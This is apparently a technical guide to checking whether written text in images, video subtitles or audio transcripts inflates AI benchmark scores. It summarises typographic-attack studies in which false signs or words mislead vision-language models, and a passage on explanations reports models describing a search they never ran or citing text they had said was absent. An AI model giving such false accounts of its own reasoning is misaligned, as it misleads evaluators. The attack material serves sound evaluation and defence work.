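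These results don't show how much of the answer was in the image's text, because a caption also describes objects, colours and positions. Captions can also introduce errors. In one example, the caption described a small, partly hidden yellow cube as apparently "cylindrical or rounded", and the model that received the caption answered "a cylinder". An evaluator can measure the value of the words more directly by using the same formula with accuracy on OCR transcripts instead of captions.

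Adding text to an item can also show how readily a model uses that text. *AI Knows Where You Are* paired photographs with captions that named the place, written in the style of social media posts. The share of answers within 20 kilometres rose from 38.2% to 96.5% for o3, and from 28.1% to 82.7% for a weaker model, Llama 3.2 90B. The models use a place name when they have one, but typed captions are easier to read than a sign across the street.

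### A paired test

After the runs, the evaluator has to decide whether the change could be due to chance. Suppose a model answers 200 items with the original images and again with the text masked. The results fall into four groups:

| | Right with text masked | Wrong with text masked |
|---|---|---|
| Right with original image | 110 | 30 |
| Wrong with original image | 6 | 54 |

The model got 140 of the 200 items right with the original images and 116 with the text masked, so its score fell from 70% to 58%. The two results differ on 36 items. The model got 30 of these right only with the original images and 6 only with the text masked, which accounts for the 12-point fall: (30 − 6)/200 = 12%.

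*McNemar's test* uses only those 36 items. If masking had no effect, an item whose result changed would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, and we would expect about 18 of each. If *b* is the number of items right only with the text and *c* is the number right only without it, then

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 6)² / 36 = 16.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so 16 is strong evidence of an effect. When *b* + *c* is less than about 25, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, as for coin tosses. Here the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 is about 0.00007.

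The size of the effect matters more than the test. With *n* items, the standard error of the change is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(36 − 576/200) / 200 = 2.9 percentage points.

The 95% interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives a fall of between 6.4 and 17.6 points. If the evaluator had treated the results as two separate groups of 200 items, the interval would have been about 3 to 21 points. Pairing makes the estimate more precise because both runs contain the same easy and difficult items.

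Some of the 30 items would have changed anyway because the model's answers vary, and others may have changed because the mask hid something useful, so 30 is not a count of text leaks. The six items that changed in the other direction may also be random, or their text may have misled the model. To account for damage from the mask, the evaluator should use the same test to compare the run with the text masked and the run with other areas masked.

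McNemar's test requires knowing how each item changed. Most papers publish only the totals, but these can still be informative. In the Korean test, o3 had 51 of 120 answers within 20 kilometres before redaction and 49 after. Even if those two losses were the only changes, the fall could easily be chance. GPT-4o mini fell from 46 to 28, which is significant at the 5% level even in the least favourable case, where all 46 original successes became failures and 28 other items became successes (χ² = 18²/74 = 4.4).

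McNemar's test needs one answer to each version of an item. When a model answers each version several times, the evaluator can average the results for each item and use a *bootstrap* instead. The bootstrap draws a new sample from the original items at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the average change. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form a 95% confidence interval. Wang and colleagues used this method for their edited answer options, with 20 runs for each version. If several questions share an image, the evaluator should sample images rather than questions, because the same text can affect every question about an image.

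### Why a model's explanation is weaker evidence

In a matched pair, only the image changes, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the edit. Checking whether the model's explanation mentions the text is easier but less reliable, because a model can mention a sign that made no difference to its answer or use one without mentioning it.

Wang and colleagues compared both kinds of evidence in the 200 medical images with arrows and other marks. They used GPT-5.4 to judge how often the models' explanations mentioned or relied on the marks, and they removed the marks to measure how accuracy changed.

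| Models | Explanations citing the mark | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma (2 configurations) | 41.4% | +0.23 |
| Qwen3.5 (6) | 40.7% | −1.82 |
| Qwen3-VL (5) | 36.6% | −0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 (3) | 19.0% | −1.18 |

Explanations from MedGemma and Qwen3.5 mentioned the marks about equally often, but only Qwen3.5 lost accuracy without them. Explanations from the GPT-5.4 models mentioned them half as often as those from Qwen3-VL, yet the GPT-5.4 models lost slightly more accuracy. The explanations were therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect, although the changes are small and the exact order of the model families may be due to chance. These marks aren't text, but there is little reason to expect explanations to be more reliable about labels.

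A model's explanation can describe events that didn't happen. Li and colleagues gave the models no access to outside services, but in one explanation Gemini 2.5 Pro described searching for the name on a medical building's sign and finding an exact match in Street View. It then gave an address in the wrong Indiana city, with the highest confidence. In another case, o3 correctly identified Philadelphia City Hall in its explanation and reported no readable signs, but then cited English and Chinese text as evidence for Honolulu and gave a Honolulu address as its answer.

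An explanation is still useful for choosing what to test next. If a photograph has five signs and the model's answer changes when all of them are covered, the explanation may suggest which one mattered. The evaluator can then cover only that sign and run the item again.

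## Replacing the text to see what the model follows

A model can do worse after masking for several reasons, and its wrong answers may not show which one applies. Replacing the words gives more specific evidence. Suppose an evaluator edits the motorway photograph from near Seattle so that the signs read "Lisbon" instead of "Shoreline". If the model answers "Lisbon", it followed the signs, because a smudge left by the edit might make its answer less accurate but wouldn't make it choose Lisbon.

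A wrong answer can also match the false text by chance, especially in a multiple-choice test, so the evaluator needs to compare the results with those from a version that has no text. Suppose the false text names a wrong option on each of 200 items. If the model picks that option on 60 items with the text and on 16 without it, the text accounts for about 44 of those choices, or 22% of the items.

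### Five versions of each scene

SIGNPOST-Bench is the most thorough replacement test for geolocation. Li, Liu and colleagues made four edited versions of each of 5,111 photographs, giving 25,555 images including the originals. About two-thirds of the scenes are street views from Google and Baidu, and the rest are web photographs with known coordinates. The table describes the five versions and gives the average results for 20 models. A higher localisation score is better, and the last column shows how much further the answers were from the true location than on the Blank version.

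| Version | Text in the image | Localisation score | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | 47.1 | – |
| Blank | Selected text removed | 37.7 | 0 |
| Similar | New text that suits the true location | 44.4 | −379 km |
| Random | Unrelated text in a different language or script | 30.7 | +959 km |
| Adversarial | The name of a real place on a different continent | 29.9 | +1,577 km |

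To make the edits, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose up to three pieces of text in each photograph and wrote three replacements for each. It usually received the true location so that it could choose a conflicting false one. The image editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 then removed the text or drew the replacement in the same position, starting from the original photograph each time. Li, Liu and colleagues also tried using a small Qwen model to write the replacements, but 84.5% of its false texts were identical across images, so the benchmark would mostly have measured how models react to a few place names.

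Human raters checked 120 of the edited images. They could read all of the new text in 105 images and some of it in the other 15. They gave the text an average of 4.0 out of 5 for looking natural, though the ratings varied a lot. On a scale where 1 means no damage, they rated damage to the surrounding scene at 1.14. The check didn't include any Blank images, so there is no direct evidence of how cleanly the editor removed text. Any words left legible would make the Blank scores too high, and damage to the scenery would make them too low.

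### The three measures

The *localisation score* (Li, Liu and colleagues call it Weighted Localization Accuracy) turns the distance *d* in kilometres between the model's answer and the true location into a number from 0 to 100:

localisation score = 100 × exp(−0.005*d*).

An exact answer scores 100, an answer 50 kilometres away scores 78, and one 139 kilometres away scores 50. At 1,000 kilometres the score is below 1, so it hardly distinguishes an answer in the wrong country from one on the wrong continent.

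The *text bias score* does make that distinction, because it is measured in kilometres. It compares the error on an edited image with the error on the Blank version of the same scene:

text bias score = error with the new text − error with the text removed.

In one street view, the editor replaced "Lonsdale St" with "Rue de Rivoli". Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer was 41 kilometres from the right place on the Blank version and 16,771 kilometres away with the false sign. Its text bias score is the difference, 16,730 kilometres. A negative score means the new text helped. The score doesn't measure how far the answer moved, so an answer that moves from 100 kilometres east of the right place to 100 kilometres west of it scores zero.

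The *trap-fit rate* measures whether answers go where the false text points. It is the share of answers within 50 kilometres of the false place:

trap-fit rate = answers within 50 km of the false place / scenes whose false place has known coordinates.

Gemini's answer to the "Rue de Rivoli" image was within 15 kilometres of that street in Paris, so it counts towards the rate. If 3 of 181 answers are within 50 kilometres of their false places, the rate is 1.7%.

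### How far the text moved the answers

All 20 models scored higher on the original images than on the Blank ones, by an average of 9.40 points. This agrees with the masking tests on other photographs. The Similar images help to rule out damage from the editing as the main cause, because the editor worked on the same areas of those images and the models scored only 2.7 points lower on them than on the originals.

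The Similar images aren't a perfect control, because the model that wrote the new text usually had the true location and may have written a more helpful sign than the real one. In 20 of the 80 combinations of model and photo collection, the model scored higher with the Similar text than with the original. These were mostly models that did poorly on the originals. For example, Grok 4 scored 17.1 on the original Baidu street views and 26.9 with the Similar text.

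False place names raised the median error from 282 kilometres on the original images to 1,347 kilometres. The share of answers more than 2,500 kilometres off rose from 11.7% to 31.7%. These figures combine two effects, because the edit removes a true clue and adds a false one. The localisation score fell by 17.2 points between the Original and Adversarial versions. Removing the text alone lowered it by 9.4 points, and the false text accounts for the other 7.8.

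Random text lowered the score by 7.0 points from Blank, almost as much as false place names did. A fall in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model followed a particular name. Random text is also not neutral, because it is in a different language or script. A Thai shop sign in a Brazilian street names no false place but still suggests Thailand. An evaluator who wants a neutral replacement should use common words in the language of the scene.

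### How often the answers reached the false place

The trap-fit rates ranged from 6.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 20.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Since the writing model had to pick a false place on a different continent from the photograph, very few answers should have been that close to it by chance. In one image, the new text included the French for "Welcome to the Port of Marseille". Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered within 2 kilometres of the right place on the Blank version, but with the false text, it and nine other models answered within 50 kilometres of Marseille.

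The rates probably understate how often models followed false text. The Marseille image also included the word "Sydney", and a model that followed it instead would not have counted. A photograph from Virginia had two false names, "Bondi Removals" and "Tata Motors", which point to Sydney and India. A model that infers only the country from the text can also miss the false place by hundreds of kilometres. But widening the circle from 50 to 500 kilometres added less than 5 percentage points to the rate in a check of two models on the scenes with the most revealing text.

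The rates are less precise than they seem. Li, Liu and colleagues found coordinates for the false place in 1,732 scenes, but the published percentages fit a smaller number. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on Google street views is 1.66%, which fits 3 out of 181, but no whole number out of the 701 street views with coordinates gives that percentage. The rates for the other three collections fit 188, 185 and 160 scenes. The lowest rates on the street views are therefore based on two or three answers per model. The overall rate is the average of the four collections, although rates were between 14% and 36% on one set of web photographs and between 1% and 15% on the Google street views.

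For each scene with known coordinates, Li, Liu and colleagues also measured how much closer the model's answer was to the false place than its answer on the Blank version. On average, every model's answers moved closer, by 343 to 1,926 kilometres. But for 11 of the 20 models the median was less than 4 kilometres, and only 44.5% to 60.6% of answers moved closer. False text usually made little difference, but it could move an answer across an ocean when a model followed it.

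### Which text mattered most

The table shows average localisation scores for the three tiers of text into which the researchers sorted these scenes.

| Original text | Original | Blank | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could appear almost anywhere, such as a global brand | 45.3 | 41.0 | 34.0 |
| Suggests a language or region | 47.3 | 38.4 | 30.1 |
| Names a specific place or local business | 59.7 | 45.4 | 34.5 |

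Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that scenes with specific text are the most vulnerable to false text, because the score fell by 25.1 points between the Original and Adversarial versions. But 14.3 of those points come from losing the true text. Between Blank and Adversarial, the score fell by 10.9 points in these scenes and by 7.1 in scenes where the text could appear almost anywhere. The effect of false text therefore does increase from tier to tier, but much less than it appears to when Adversarial is compared with Original.

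The Blank column supports the screening step described earlier. Removing a specific name reduced the models' performance more than three times as much as removing a global brand. An evaluator who can repair only some of the photographs should start with those that name a place.

### False labels on objects

In *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues did a similar test with objects. They photographed 1,162 scenes in which an object stands next to a handwritten sticky note with an unrelated word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". For comparison, they made a second version of each photo with the writing covered in the colour of the note. A third version has the same word in a computer font.

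The test covered 99 models of the same general type as CLIP, which compare an image with pieces of text and don't write answers. The handwritten word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and the computer-drawn word lowered it by 36. Notes that took up more of the picture had more effect.

The test also included vision-language models, which had to choose between the object and the word on the note. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of them.

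| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Computer-drawn word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1 | 39.5 | 44.0 |

The prompt offers only two options, so every wrong answer is the word on the note. Almost all the models recognised nearly every object when the writing was covered, so nearly all the errors must come from the writing. LLaVA-Llama3 chose the word more often than the object. Its score might be higher in a test with open answers, because the two-option prompt also puts the false word in the question, and a model can't answer "a clock with a note beside it".

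The handwritten and computer-drawn words led to the same outcome on 81% of the images, averaged over the vision-language models. This is reasonable evidence that an evaluator can add false text by computer instead of photographing real labels. The results match more closely in total than on individual images, so conclusions about a single item still need care.

### Reading and ignoring text in the same scene

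A model that can't read will do very well on a benchmark that only rewards ignoring written words. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with RIO-Bench. Its validation set has 3,166 photographs, each with one question about an object and one about the text in the scene. Each question appears both with and without a false word added to the picture.

For the object question, the model chooses from four options, and the false word is one of the wrong ones. For the text question, it has to read the original writing while a contradictory word appears elsewhere in the image. Waseda and colleagues never placed the added words over the original writing. For the text question, they also avoided placing them close to the words the model had to read, because such images could confuse people too. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the difficulty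 levels of the false words.

| Model | Object question | With false word | Text question | With false word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.1 | 72.4 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.5 | 73.7 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.5 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 95.5 | 59.2 | 65.5 | 56.2 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 92.1 | 51.3 | 72.3 | 66.3 |

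False words lowered accuracy on the object questions by 20 to 41 points, even though answering them required no reading. They lowered accuracy on the text questions by only 4 to 9 points. The two drops aren't directly comparable, because the object questions offer the false word as an answer option, while the text questions are open-ended.

All six models are small and fairly old. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) later reported a similar result for Qwen3-VL-4B, which answered 63.0% of the object questions correctly when the pictures contained false words.

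Waseda and colleagues also found that training a model to resist false words can make it worse at answering questions about text, unless the training includes questions that require reading. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 16,000 object questions with false words. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 72.4% to 98.7%, but its accuracy on ordinary text questions fell from 84.0% to 68.5%. The same training reduced LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on text questions from 54.5% to 15.3%. When half of the training questions required reading, Qwen3-VL-8B still reached 98.7% on the object questions and kept its accuracy on the text questions, at 84.1%.

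Training only the language model worked almost as well as training the whole system, while training only the image encoder didn't work. This suggests that the language model largely determines whether these systems use the words the encoder passes on. A new version of a model could therefore respond very differently to false text even if its encoder hasn't changed, so an evaluator should repeat the replacement test for each version.

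### Whether a warning helps

There is only weak evidence that warning the model about misleading text helps, though it is easy to try. When Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their prompt, it made almost no difference.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini on images with false place names. One prompt told the model to report what the scenery suggested, what the text suggested and whether the two agreed, then give a location. A second prompt also warned it about conflicts. The researchers counted how often each model reported that the text and the scenery disagreed.

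| Model | Prompt | Conflicts noticed | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Coordinates only | – | 36.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Report the evidence | 14.2% | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Report the evidence, with warning | 49.0% | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Coordinates only | – | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | Report the evidence | 32.8% | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | Report the evidence, with warning | 19.3% | 18.7 |

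The warning made Gemini report more than three times as many conflicts, but its score fell by a point. GPT-4o mini reported fewer conflicts with the warning, and its score rose by 3.6 points but was still lower than with the simple prompt. The conflict rate covers only images with false text, so a model could reach 100% by reporting a conflict every time. Gemini may have reported some of the extra conflicts because the prompt implied that one was likely.

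The warning's effect also varied widely between collections. On Google street views, it raised Gemini's score from 46.3 to 51.5. On Baidu street views, it lowered the score from 28.1 to 20.1, even though Gemini detected 58.8% of the conflicts, up from 10.9%. One possible reason is that the editor replaced at most three pieces of text in each scene, so a model that disregards all the text also loses the correct information on the remaining signs.

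The warning sometimes works as intended. For the Virginia photograph with "Bondi Removals" on it, Gemini answered Sydney when it only had to report the evidence. With the warning, it relied on the scenery, and its answer was within 5.5 kilometres of the right place.

Prompting a model to describe an image's visual details before answering the question also has mixed results. Waseda and colleagues tested an existing two-step prompt of this kind. On object questions with false words, four of the six models improved, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which rose from 65.9% to 76.1%, but Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 72.4% to 64.0%. Five of the six also became worse at ordinary text questions. *CrossCheck-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can detect contradictions between images and text, likewise found only marginal gains from step-by-step prompts.

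An instruction may work better if it reaches the image encoder, which usually doesn't receive the question. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes instructions along with the image. Telling this encoder to ignore text made it more resistant to false class names pasted onto photographs. This doesn't help an evaluator testing an ordinary commercial model, and a prompt that changes the model's behaviour would also change what the benchmark measures.

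### Why following false text doesn't measure score inflation

A replacement test measures susceptibility, which is how readily a model follows text that conflicts with the picture. Score inflation depends on how much the true text helped. For some of the models in SIGNPOST-Bench, the table compares the gain from true text (Original score minus Blank score) with the loss from false text (Blank score minus Adversarial score).

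| Model | Gain from true text | Loss from false text | Trap-fit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.7 | 5.4 | 6.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 12.0 | 10.0 | 15.9% |
| Grok 4 | 11.1 | 9.2 | 19.9% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 4.7 | 5.2 | 9.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash gained the most from true text of all 20 models but had the second-lowest trap-fit rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest trap-fit rate but gained less than half as much from true text. Across all models, the rank correlation between the gain and the trap-fit rate is about −0.4. With so few models this could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the most easily misled models also have the most inflated scores.

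The two can differ because true text usually agrees with the scenery. A capable model may use a street name to narrow its answer from a country to a city, yet reject the name of a city on another continent because nothing else in the image fits it. Another model may recognise the Eiffel Tower without a sign that reads "Paris", so the sign adds nothing to its score, but still answer "Tokyo" if the sign is changed to read "Tokyo".

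A model can therefore resist false text and still have an inflated score. The false places in SIGNPOST-Bench are on different continents, which makes the conflict easier to detect, as o3 did with the false coordinates in Patterson's photographs. A name from a neighbouring region would be a more sensitive test. RIO-Bench gives some support for this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 71.5% when the false word was distantly related to the object and 58.0% when it was closely related, as "fire hydrant" is to "traffic sign".

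The appearance of the new text may also affect the model's answer. Some of the edited signs look unnatural, and a model might rely on them less than on real ones. But a freshly drawn sign can be clearer than the worn one it replaced, which would make the model more likely to follow it. An evaluator can reduce both problems by matching the size, contrast and lettering of the original, then checking that a model can read the old and new text about equally well.

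The SIGNPOST-Bench results may also depend on the standard prompt, which required models to output only a pair of coordinates, so they couldn't weigh the evidence in their visible answers. In the test of two models, asking for the evidence first helped Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly and harmed GPT-4o mini, so it isn't clear whether the coordinates-only rule improved or worsened the results overall. The benchmark also predates the newest models, which may handle conflicts better.

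Changing a different clue in the same scene can show whether the model gives text special weight. *GeoCloak* (2026), which aims to protect privacy, uses a model to identify and rank the clues to a photograph's location, such as signs, road markings and vegetation, then makes small edits to one or a few of them. An evaluator could use this method to change the road markings in one copy of a photograph and the street sign in another. If only the new sign changes the answer, the model relied more on the sign than on the markings in that scene.

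## Re-checking an evaluation when the model gains a new input

A text leak occurs when an image contains writing that gives away the answer and the model can read and interpret it. A newer model may read the same writing better, so an item can be sound for one model and leak for its successor. If the successor scores higher, the gain may come from the target skill, from text that was illegible in the older model's input, or from both.

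Six changes should trigger a new check.

| Change | What the model may now be able to use | First test |
|---|---|---|
| First image input | Any writing in pictures that the evaluator used to leave out or describe | A full text screen of the images |
| Higher resolution | Small or distant writing | Transcripts of the same images by the old and new versions |
| Tools that crop and enlarge | Small writing anywhere in the file | The same items with the tools on and off |
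| Video | Subtitles, captions and signs that appear briefly | The question and transcript without frames |
| Audio | Spoken words | The question and transcript without the recording |
| Screen access | Window titles, tabs, file names and other open documents | OCR on saved screenshots |

The argument for a new check after first image input or screen access is based only on how these inputs work. Measurements also support a new check for the other four.

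### First image input

If a benchmark has only tested text models, nobody has had much reason to look for writing in its pictures. The evaluator may have left the pictures out or replaced each one with a typed description. Someone describing a motorway photograph for a geolocation test would probably write "overhead signs" and omit the place names because they give away the answer, but the photograph still contains them. The benchmark therefore needs the whole screening procedure before it is used with a model that accepts images, even if the typed version passed every check.

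A text-only model may already have had some access to pictures. If it can run code, it can run OCR software on an attached image file. An evaluator should check which files and tools the model receives, as well as whether it officially accepts images.

### Higher resolution

Shrinking an image for the encoder also shrinks any letters in it, so a version of the system that accepts larger images may be able to read smaller writing. Suppose a street name is 20 pixels high in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide. A system that shrinks the photograph to 1,000 pixels wide leaves letters 5 pixels high, which are probably illegible. If the next version accepts images 2,000 pixels wide, the letters are 10 pixels high and a good model may be able to read them, in which case the item leaks even though nobody has changed it.

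*Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much resolution can change a score. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-27B on 700 first-person video clips of about ten minutes each. With 512 frames at a quarter of their original width and height, the model scored 82.1%. When they also supplied 128 frames at full size, it scored 87.6% on the same questions.

The extra detail could have helped with small objects as well as writing. But in a separate test on Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos, accuracy fell most at low resolution on questions that involved reading text or recognising attributes. Small writing is therefore one of the first things to check if a score rises after an increase in resolution.

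### Tools that crop and enlarge

Enlarging an image can spread each letter over more of the encoder's patches, although it adds no information. Making an image four times as wide and four times as tall gives sixteen times as many patches, unless the system shrinks it again. A model with a tool for enlarging images can sometimes read a label that was too small in the original view.

*VIALS-AA* (2026), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, shows how current models use such tools. It is a version of a Handshake AI benchmark, with 161 tasks about scientific images. Models can run code and inspect images. Each model attempts every task three times, and a task counts towards its score only if all three answers are correct.

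In one task, the model has to estimate the weight of protein spot 22 from an image of a gel that separates proteins by weight. The image is only 412 by 409 pixels. GPT-6 Astra opened it, enlarged it fourfold and gave the correct range, 40–50 kilodaltons, in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It enlarged the area around the spot, raised the contrast and used the scale to calculate a weight of about 48.7 kilodaltons.

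Grok 4.7 looked at 20 views over 27 turns and wrongly answered 50–70 kilodaltons. In its last marked-up image, it had circled the printed number "22" and the tip of the arrow, and its answer cited both. Artificial Analysis suggests that it used the label's position instead of the faint spot's. Claude's measurements put the label at about 53 kilodaltons, which fits this explanation. The number is a necessary part of the question, but it still seems to have misled the model. This is one attempt by one model, so it can't show how common the error is.

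The number of tool calls is a poor measure of how much the tools helped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, but Claude made 3.6 times as many calls per task. Saving every crop and running OCR on it is more informative, because the crops show which writing the model enlarged and may contain text that the original screening missed. They don't show that the model used the text, so the evaluator still needs to mask it and rerun the item with the same tools.

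### Video

The evaluator may supply subtitles as a text file alongside the frames, or they may be burned into the pixels. Leaving out the file or covering the burned-in text removes only one of these sources, so a check should test the two separately.

*Synopses of Movie Narratives* (Sun, Chao and colleagues, 2022) dealt with burned-in subtitles before current video models existed. Its dataset, SyMoN, contains 5,193 short video summaries of films and television series from YouTube. One task is to find the video that matches a piece of narration. If the subtitles repeat the narration, a program can find the match by OCR alone, without understanding the story.

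To prevent this, the researchers ran a text detector on 100 random frames from each video. They then blacked out the smallest rectangle that covered all the subtitles in those frames. One rectangle per video was usually enough because subtitles rarely move. The method is quick, but it hides part of the picture even when no subtitle is showing, and it leaves signs and title cards visible elsewhere in the frame.

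To measure what subtitles supplied as text can reveal, Dong and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 2,232 Video-MME questions about videos with subtitles.

| Input besides the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 16 full-size frames | 56.18 |
| 256 quarter-size frames | 63.13 |
| Transcript, no frames | 61.56 |
| 256 quarter-size frames and transcript | 73.12 |

The transcript alone was almost as useful as 256 frames and more useful than 16. The wording of the questions probably explains only a small part of this result. On 468 other questions, about videos without subtitles, the model scored 30.56% from the question alone, compared with 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

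Whether these subtitles count as a leak depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If it is understanding of a whole video, including what people say, speech is ordinary evidence. If it is visual understanding, a score with subtitles is hard to interpret. Subtitles can also hide a real difference between two systems. Dong and colleagues' method of choosing frames beat the 256-frame version by 2.15 points without subtitles. With subtitles, it scored 0.99 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

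The effect varies between models and types of question. *DATAVISTA* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same 50 frames from videos about data, with and without the subtitles as text. Subtitles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 50.2% to 60.7% on questions that required combining information over time. Its score on questions about the video's narrative and design fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.6%. On the first type of question, GPT-5 was 1.5 points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash without subtitles and 2.1 points behind with them.

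The number of frames also affects which text a model receives. If a caption with a speaker's name appears for 4 seconds in a ten-minute video, sixteen evenly spaced frames, 37.5 seconds apart, have about an 11% chance (4/37.5) of including it. With 256 frames, 2.3 seconds apart, at least one always includes it. *MME-VideoOCR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models need high resolution and enough frames to read text in videos reliably. A change in the default frame rate is therefore a reason to repeat the screen, even if the model is the same.

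False subtitles can show whether a model follows writing in a video. In *INFACT*, Yang, Min and colleagues (2026) added subtitles to the picture in random segments of their videos. Some were irrelevant, and others contradicted the correct answer, for example by saying that someone was closing a door while the video showed them opening it. They then counted how many of each model's originally correct answers stayed correct. On questions about what the video showed, Gemini 3 Flash kept 91.4% of them, GPT-5.1 kept 82.3%, and VideoLLaMA2-7B, an older open model, kept 56.4%.

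Garbled and badly timed subtitles did much less harm. The same three models kept between 91% and 96% of their correct answers, which suggests that the false statements mattered more than the presence of extra text. But some of the misleading subtitles also kept people from reaching the original answer. Three annotators found 94.0% of the videos with these subtitles still answerable, and the majority chose the original answer in 94.5% of those, or only about 89% of the whole sample. The models' losses therefore overstate how easily they were misled. As with false signs in photographs, these results don't show how much true subtitles inflate a score.

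### Audio

If a test is supposed to measure how well a model judges the voice in a recording, the words can give away the answer, just as writing in a picture can. For example, "I'm so happy" suggests an emotion even in a typed transcript.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark designed to separate listening from transcribing. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotion. In one group of recordings, an actor says a neutral sentence such as "It's eleven o'clock" in an emotional voice. In a second group, the words and the voice agree, and in a third they conflict, as in sarcasm. A fourth group has no words, only sounds such as laughs and sighs. The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro in per cent.

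| Type of recording | Recording only | Recording and transcript | Always choosing the most common emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 34.9 | 41.7 | 16.9 |
| Words and voice agree | 37.6 | 40.2 | 26.5 |
| Words and voice conflict | 36.9 | 42.6 | 39.0 |
| No words | 15.7 | – | 32.6 |

When words and voice agreed, Gemini scored 38.8% from the transcript alone, slightly more than from the recording. A benchmark made up of such recordings couldn't show whether the model used the voice at all. On the neutral sentences, Gemini was about twice as accurate as always choosing the most common emotion, so it did use the voice to some extent. Adding a transcript can also lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B fell from 34.0% to 19.8% on the neutral sentences, probably because the typed words led it to answer "neutral" more often.

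*When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on synthetic speech in which the words sometimes conflicted with the tone of voice. The models had to name both the emotion in the voice and the sentiment of the words. When the voice was angry, they got both right in 51–88% of recordings with negative words, but only 0–44% of those with positive words. The models had probably inferred much of the anger from the words. The task is hard for people too. By majority vote, three listeners identified the intended emotion in 64.6% of a sample.

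A newer study suggests a good set of controls. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 92 tasks from six benchmarks. They ran every item with five inputs: the question alone, a transcript, a synthetic reading of the transcript, the original recording, and the recording with its transcript. The synthetic reading keeps the words but replaces the speaker's voice and removes background sounds, so

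recording gain = accuracy with the original recording − accuracy with the synthetic reading.

The researchers used one female and one male synthetic voice and averaged the results, so if a question asks for the speaker's sex, a model that relies on the synthetic voice will be right half the time, the same as by guessing. The gain may also reflect other differences between natural and synthetic speech. As a check, they calculated how much the recording added when the model already had the transcript, and found the same general pattern.

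On tasks that need only the words, the recording gain was close to zero. On tasks about the recording as a whole, such as the speaker's emotion or age, it was 27.7 points for Gemini and 9.8 for the average open model. On tasks about details of the speech, such as which word the speaker stressed, it was 26.4 points for Gemini and 3.1 for the average open model. The best models therefore do use the voice. An evaluator shouldn't assume that results from older models still apply.

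Peng and colleagues also had to drop a task about stress. Its answer key gave the dictionary stress of single words, which a model can usually infer from the spelling. Gemini answered 92.5% of 40 items correctly from the transcript.

A new version of a model can depend on words much less than the previous one. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), words accounted for 97.7% of the variation in Qwen2-Audio's judgements of tone, but only 27.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni, a later model from the same developer. The measure exaggerates the role of words for every model, but the gap between these two remained after a correction. Qwen2.5-Omni's results on LISTEN show that greater sensitivity to the voice doesn't mean a model's judgements are right.

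The same model should do all the runs. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) examined whether models make more mistakes when words and voice disagree. On one set of recordings, the association between disagreement and mistakes in the transcript-only run changed direction when GPT-5.2 replaced OpenAI's audio model. An evaluator who uses a text model for the transcript and an audio model for the recording can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the voice or from the change of model.

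A higher score from the transcript doesn't always mean that a task leaks. In *SEABED* (2026), a benchmark of Southeast Asian speech, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 82.0% on one task when given clean transcripts and 59.0% when given the recordings. The speech was in dialect, so recognising the words was the hard part. If the task is meant to test that skill, the transcript removes the difficulty.

### Screen access

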